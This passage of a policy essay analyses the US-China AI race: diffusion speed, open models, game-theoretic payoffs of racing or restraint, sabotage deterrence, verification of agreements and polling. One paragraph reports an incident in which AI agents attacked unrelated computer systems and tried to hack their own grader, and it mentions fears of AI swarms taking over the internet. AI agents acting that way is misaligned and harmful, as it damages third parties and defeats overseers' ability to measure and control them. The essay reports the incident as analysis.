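Ding applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's 2028 paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply published in his newsletter, ChinAI, in May 2026. He first noted that Amodei's predicted date of 2026 or 2027 had become 2028 in the new paper. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has heard the whole time that AGI was two years away.

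That is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but this slip is small and still within Amodei's outer limit of 2030. A forecast can slip several times and still come true before the decade ends.

Ding's case on adoption is stronger. He found the same slow spread in more than ten general-purpose technologies. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than eye-catching weapons. Anthropic based its estimate of "weeks, not years" on the war in Ukraine, where each cycle of developing and testing weapons now takes weeks. An army can probably load a better model onto its existing drones that quickly, but reorganising its supply system around AI is a much bigger job, and the historical evidence is about changes of that size.

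Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the benefits of export controls shrink and their long-term drawbacks, such as a more independent Chinese chip industry, matter more.

### Which country adopts faster?

Ding thinks the United States adopts technology faster. He says China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. His main example is cloud computing, through which many firms reach AI models. China has large providers such as Alibaba, but its businesses are half as likely as American ones to use the cloud. In a forthcoming paper, he also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technologies, facilities and staff between the civilian and military sectors. He therefore rejects the common belief that China is better at moving civilian technology into its armed forces.

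Other analysts think China is deploying AI faster. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deployment, and points to its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. The USCC sees a self-reinforcing process in which cheap open models speed up adoption in Chinese industry, and industrial use produces data for better models. Robots are the usual evidence for this view. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000. But China has several times as many factory workers, so the difference per worker is much smaller. And many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI.

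The two sides largely measure different parts of the economy. Cloud use mainly reflects activity in offices and services, and robot numbers mainly reflect activity in factories. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reports that a RAND study found a similar division among AI developers. American developers concentrate on software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity, while Chinese developers are more involved in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy. The study covers companies that build AI, so it is only indirect evidence about those that use it.

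Surveys of users do not settle the question either. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a McKinsey survey that put Greater China and North America level in commercial use of AI, but it also warns that the available measures rest on contradictory definitions of diffusion. For instance, good digital infrastructure gives American firms access to AI but does not guarantee that they use it. In CFR's *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, Rebecca Patterson calls it premature to assume that the United States will be the economic winner from AI.

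Either country could therefore be country B, and the answer may differ by industry. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's economy and about a tenth of America's, so each country may be adopting AI fastest where it has most to gain. Beijing's adoption targets for 2030 do not change this assessment, because they don't measure actual adoption.

### Could AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

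AI might do some of the work needed to adopt it, such as connecting old software to new, cleaning up a company's data or training its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. If so, decades of evidence about slow adoption could be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Recursive self-improvement would strengthen this objection, because it could produce AI capable of most of that work within a few years.

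The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects this soon, though its forecasts have moved in both directions. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A larger change followed in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

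Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. They then extended several trends, most of which reach the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

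This is serious evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but the dates are less certain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of 1.7 times by November had less than a 4 percent chance in even the group's most aggressive forecast. Since the model was so wrong over three months, it could be wrong again, in either direction.

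Ding addresses recursive self-improvement only briefly. He accepts that it could make AI different, then describes an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the environment in which AI agents worked. Ding infers that whole economies and armies would need much longer to make such changes. That inference is reasonable for the AI of early 2026, but better AI could take over the clean-up.

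Suppose AI makes adoption in the earlier example five times as fast in both countries, so that A needs three years and B needs two. B starts a year late and catches up only in year 3, when both reach full use. After the first year A is 33 percentage points ahead, compared with 7 in the slower version. If adoption became faster still, A would finish first. Ding's conclusion that a head start matters little depends on adoption taking much longer than the head start.

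Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In a joint essay in late 2025, they and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much stronger AGI arrived, and that such AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. The two groups now disagree mostly about whether companies will build and deploy it soon.

Even very capable AI would not remove every delay. A hospital would still have to approve a new system and accept liability for it, and a factory would still have to buy and install machines. Software firms face fewer of these obstacles. A sudden speed-up would therefore probably reach software and office work, where American developers are concentrated, before factories.

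### Chinese open models and SCSP's new argument

China's clearest success in spreading AI is in open-weight models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese labs the global default for such models. Figures cited in Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* show that the share of new adaptations of open models based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. According to Sequoia, most American AI startups seem to use Chinese open models somewhere in their products, and some Western labs use them to produce training data. Price is a large part of the appeal. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice of model as practical, based on affordability, access and agency.

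Chinese open models are popular but have brought in little money so far. They account for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but less than 4 percent of what users spend on models through Vercel, an American platform for building web applications. Huxiu's *中美AI产业未来的三种推演* (2026), a Chinese commentary, gives these figures and adds that much of the value goes to suppliers of chips, cloud services and the software around the models. Spending understates use, however, because the Chinese models are cheap. If they cost a tenth as much per use as their rivals, 4 percent of spending would represent about 29 percent of use.

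In October 2026 SCSP responded to this trend with a memo, *The Open Frontier: How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race*. According to NewsUSA's sponsored summary, *American AI Models Must Become the Global Default*, SCSP argues that technological leadership matters only if governments, companies and developers choose American AI. The United States led in wireless research, but Huawei connected much of the world because it offered lower costs, better financing and faster installation. SCSP thinks China is repeating that strategy with AI. It wants Washington to give developers of open models more computing power and capital, to pay for tools that show whether a model works for its purpose, and to regulate models by their abilities and effects, whether or not their weights are public.

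SCSP uses "diffusion" differently from Ding, who means use throughout a country's own economy. SCSP's memo is largely about whose models the world uses. If an American company raises its productivity with a Chinese model, that counts as a gain for the United States on Ding's measure but a loss on SCSP's.

The comparison with Huawei is also weaker than it looks, because a phone company that changes supplier has to replace equipment across a whole country, while a developer can often switch models with modest changes to the software. Qwen's rise shows that developers switch quickly, and they could leave Qwen just as quickly. A Chinese lead would be harder to reverse if developers came to depend on tools, technical standards or chips that work best with Chinese models. The USCC is particularly worried about standards.

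In the memo, SCSP changes its view of what the United States has to win but keeps the 2030 deadline. A new robotics commission at SCSP also wants American AI leadership to lead to robots built and deployed "at scale". Both aims depend on customers, factories and trained workers, which take years to build up. Shifting the focus from invention to adoption is a sensible response to the evidence, but it makes a 2030 deadline harder to defend unless AI itself greatly speeds up adoption.

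## Is it a race that one side must lose?

SCSP counts an American firm's use of a Chinese model as a loss. This treats the contest as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. In a zero-sum contest neither country has a reason to hold back, and a deadline makes holding back look reckless. If the contest is not zero-sum, racing could leave both countries worse off.

### The case for racing

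Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in a *Washington Post* article in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power, and that there was "no third option". If such governments took the lead, he expected them to build new tools for surveillance and cyberattack and to force foreign companies to hand over users' data.

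In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It asked for federal rules that would override state AI laws, and for the right to train models on copyrighted work. It wrote that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not. OpenAI would have wanted both measures even without a Chinese rival, so its description of the race deserves some suspicion. The worry about authoritarian AI doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, though, because AI does make surveillance and censorship cheaper. Altman's article also left room for a third option, since it called for continuing dialogue with China.

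The Trump administration adopted the idea in *Winning the Race*, its AI action plan of July 2025. The plan opens by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*) and compares this to the space race. The administration expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so "winning" mostly means selling and spreading American technology.

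The administration has not always treated every Chinese gain as an American loss. It agreed to sell China H200 chips, although some supporters defended the sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. In May 2026 a White House economic adviser said that officials were considering requiring safety tests before companies could release advanced models, as regulators do for medicines. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected that with such tests "we could lose this AI race to China", according to *People around the world see a winner on AI*.

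### A finish line, an arms race or a rivalry

An ordinary race ends when someone crosses a finish line. The race to the Moon ended in July 1969, but the Soviet Union kept its missiles and later built space stations. The wider rivalry lasted another two decades.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not fit the definition of an arms race. Scholars use the term for rivals that build up their forces or military budgets unusually fast in response to each other. At the time, AI made up less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, and Scharre thought it resembled electricity or the computer more than a weapon. Military spending on AI has grown since, but his main worry did not depend on the size of the budget. He feared that a country afraid of falling behind would put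 AI into service before testing it properly, which would endanger both sides.

A lasting rivalry has no finish line, and the two countries may trade and negotiate while they compete. Even Anthropic, which wants to "lock in" an American lead by 2028, describes the rivalry this way.

### What the payoffs show

Suppose each country can either race or slow down to make its AI safer. The invented numbers in this table show how much each country values each outcome in two versions of the contest.

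| What the countries do | If racing alone pays | If racing alone is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

If a country gains more by racing alone than it would if both slowed down, each does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is not zero-sum, because the combined payoff is 6 if both slow down, 4 if only one races and 2 if both race. In a zero-sum game, the total would always be the same, so no agreement could benefit both sides.

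Now suppose that racing is dangerous even for the country that wins, perhaps because it may lose control of its own AI, so that racing alone brings only 2. A country then does best to slow down if its rival does, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that slows down alone still gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing down is better only if *p* is above one half.

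Which version is closer to reality depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a lone racer gets 4 if all goes well and −10 if it loses control of its AI. If the probability of losing control is *r*, racing alone is worth 4 − 14*r*, which falls below 3 once *r* passes about 7 percent. Two officials who agree on everything else about China could therefore recommend opposite policies if one puts the risk at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent.

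Even if a country gains by racing while the other holds back, both can sustain restraint if the contest continues and each can see what the other is doing. Suppose each holds back until the other cheats, after which both race for good. A country that cheats gains 1 in the first round, when it gets 4 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain on average if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. A decisive window would remove the later rounds. If the winner in 2030 wins for good, neither country can expect the other to reward its restraint in 2031. An agreement is therefore harder to reach if the two countries believe in such a window, whether or not it exists.

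Both kinds of restraint require each side to check on the other. Satellites can spot large data centres, and inspectors could count chips, but neither method shows what the chips are computing. A better algorithm can also get more out of the same hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They thought these could eventually work together, but engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the tools.

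### Is the race self-fulfilling or self-defeating?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, has warned since 2018 that talk of an AI race could help start one. A government that hears its rival promise dominance will prepare for the worst, and its preparations confirm the rival's fears. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before the United States. Beijing's targets for using AI across the economy support his argument.

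Supporters of racing can reply that China's ambitions do not come from American speeches. In 2017 Beijing set a goal of leading in AI by 2030, and the founder of DeepSeek has said that his company's aim is AGI. They can also argue that a government might conceal a crash programme. These replies show that the rivalry is real, but they are weaker evidence that Beijing is racing for superintelligence, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument still holds in that narrower sense.

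*The Manhattan Trap*, which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman published in the winter after the USCC recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, accepts the racers' assumptions but argues against racing. It starts from the claim that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival that is losing might go to war to stop the other side from building it. Companies in a hurry would also be more likely to lose control of the technology, and whoever did control it could overpower democratic institutions at home. The paper therefore calls the situation a "trust dilemma", which corresponds to the version of the table in which it is dangerous to be the only side racing.

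Their argument works well against anyone who expects superintelligence to be both decisive and hard to control, but less well against someone who thinks engineers will solve the control problem in time. Aschenbrenner and Amodei have also argued that a comfortable lead makes AI safer, because the leader can pause before a dangerous step without falling behind. But the United States has led by only three to eight months since R1, which leaves little time for such a pause.

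Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argued in September 2026 that being first matters only in some areas. If a Chinese company used AI to develop a cure for a cancer, American patients could benefit too. In cybersecurity, a country that was second to find a flaw in software both countries use could be harmed within days. But one general model may be good at both tasks, so a government cannot easily race in cybersecurity while taking its time elsewhere.

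### Would a rival allow anyone to win?

SCSP's own chair, Eric Schmidt, has argued that a bid for outright victory would probably fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicts that rivals would sabotage any country that seemed close to AI dominance. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb data centres if those failed. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would try to stop one, but it still urges the United States to compete hard in chips and drones.

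The threat of sabotage lowers the table's payoff for racing alone, which makes restraint more attractive even if neither side trusts the other. It is also hard to reconcile with SCSP's deadline, because if rivals would always block a decisive victory in AI, neither side could win one before 2030.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that the deterrent would work. They pointed out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and partly in secret, so a government might not know when its rival's progress had become dangerous. Sabotage might also delay the rival only briefly, since a company can restart training elsewhere, and the attacker would be risking a war. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that threats can deter even when nobody knows exactly where the limit lies.

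*Superintelligence Strategy* treated self-improving AI as an especially dangerous step. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that this process had begun at several American companies, and Beijing publicly responded that month by agreeing to talks. Perhaps Chinese leaders do not yet see the process as a bid for dominance. Either way, the limit meant to deter both countries is hard to identify in practice.

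### The call to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

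Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, as far as they could verify it. He said that pacing did not mean halting training, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

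*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. Simple arithmetic supports him, since a six-month lead would disappear if American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese ones carried on as before. Amodei wrote that the United States would not necessarily lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown, but a delay of a year or two is longer than that lead.

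The arithmetic assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Chinese labs learn from American research and, to a disputed extent, from American models' outputs, so slower American progress would probably slow them too. Tighter chip controls could also slow them. The objection is also weak against the use of outside evaluators, who need not delay anything. It is strongest against a long slowdown by democracies alone, which would be hard to justify without evidence that China was slowing too.

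### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments began to discuss AI while still competing over it. Fudan University (2026) credited Trump's visit to Beijing in May with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks. But according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for handling serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, both governments confirmed the channel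 and promised faster work on military crisis communications.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new commitment will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell whether a person or a program approved a strike.

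None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, including those for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent told reporters that American labs still had to stay ahead. Even these modest agreements would make no sense in a zero-sum contest, where anything that helped China avoid a disaster would hurt the United States.

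### What Americans say they want

Poll results differ depending on whether the question mentions a rival. A 2025 survey that Gallup ran with SCSP asked American adults about AI rules and the speed of development in a question that did not mention China. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep its safety and security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", and only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

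Two polls in 2026 asked respondents to weigh AI safety against the risk of losing the lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters chose stricter rules despite that risk. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, described a Politico poll in which respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The survey behind Pew Research Center's *More Americans think China is the leader in developing AI* (2026) also asked how much leadership matters, but did not ask respondents to weigh it against safety.

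| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Keep safety rules, or develop AI as fast as possible? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if America may lose its lead? | Majority for stricter rules |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it that the US leads the world in AI? | 43% extremely or very, 22% not too or not at all |
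| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind? | Split |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Ortutay and Sanders) | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |

SCSP and Gallup ran another survey, of 3,152 adults, in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that 68 percent call themselves "very" or "somewhat" knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 percent a year earlier. Trust in AI stayed low, and optimism about its effects on jobs and the economy fell. The main findings concern trust, skills and work, so they do not update the 80-to-9 result.

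When people rank several goals, competition with China comes well down the list. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Pew Research Center found that 54 percent of Republicans considered American leadership in AI important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats.

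Many Americans also believe the United States has already lost its lead in AI. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent said they were level and 33 percent were unsure. Tests of the best models suggest that the United States is ahead. People who think their country is behind may interpret a question about risking its lead differently from people who think it is ahead.
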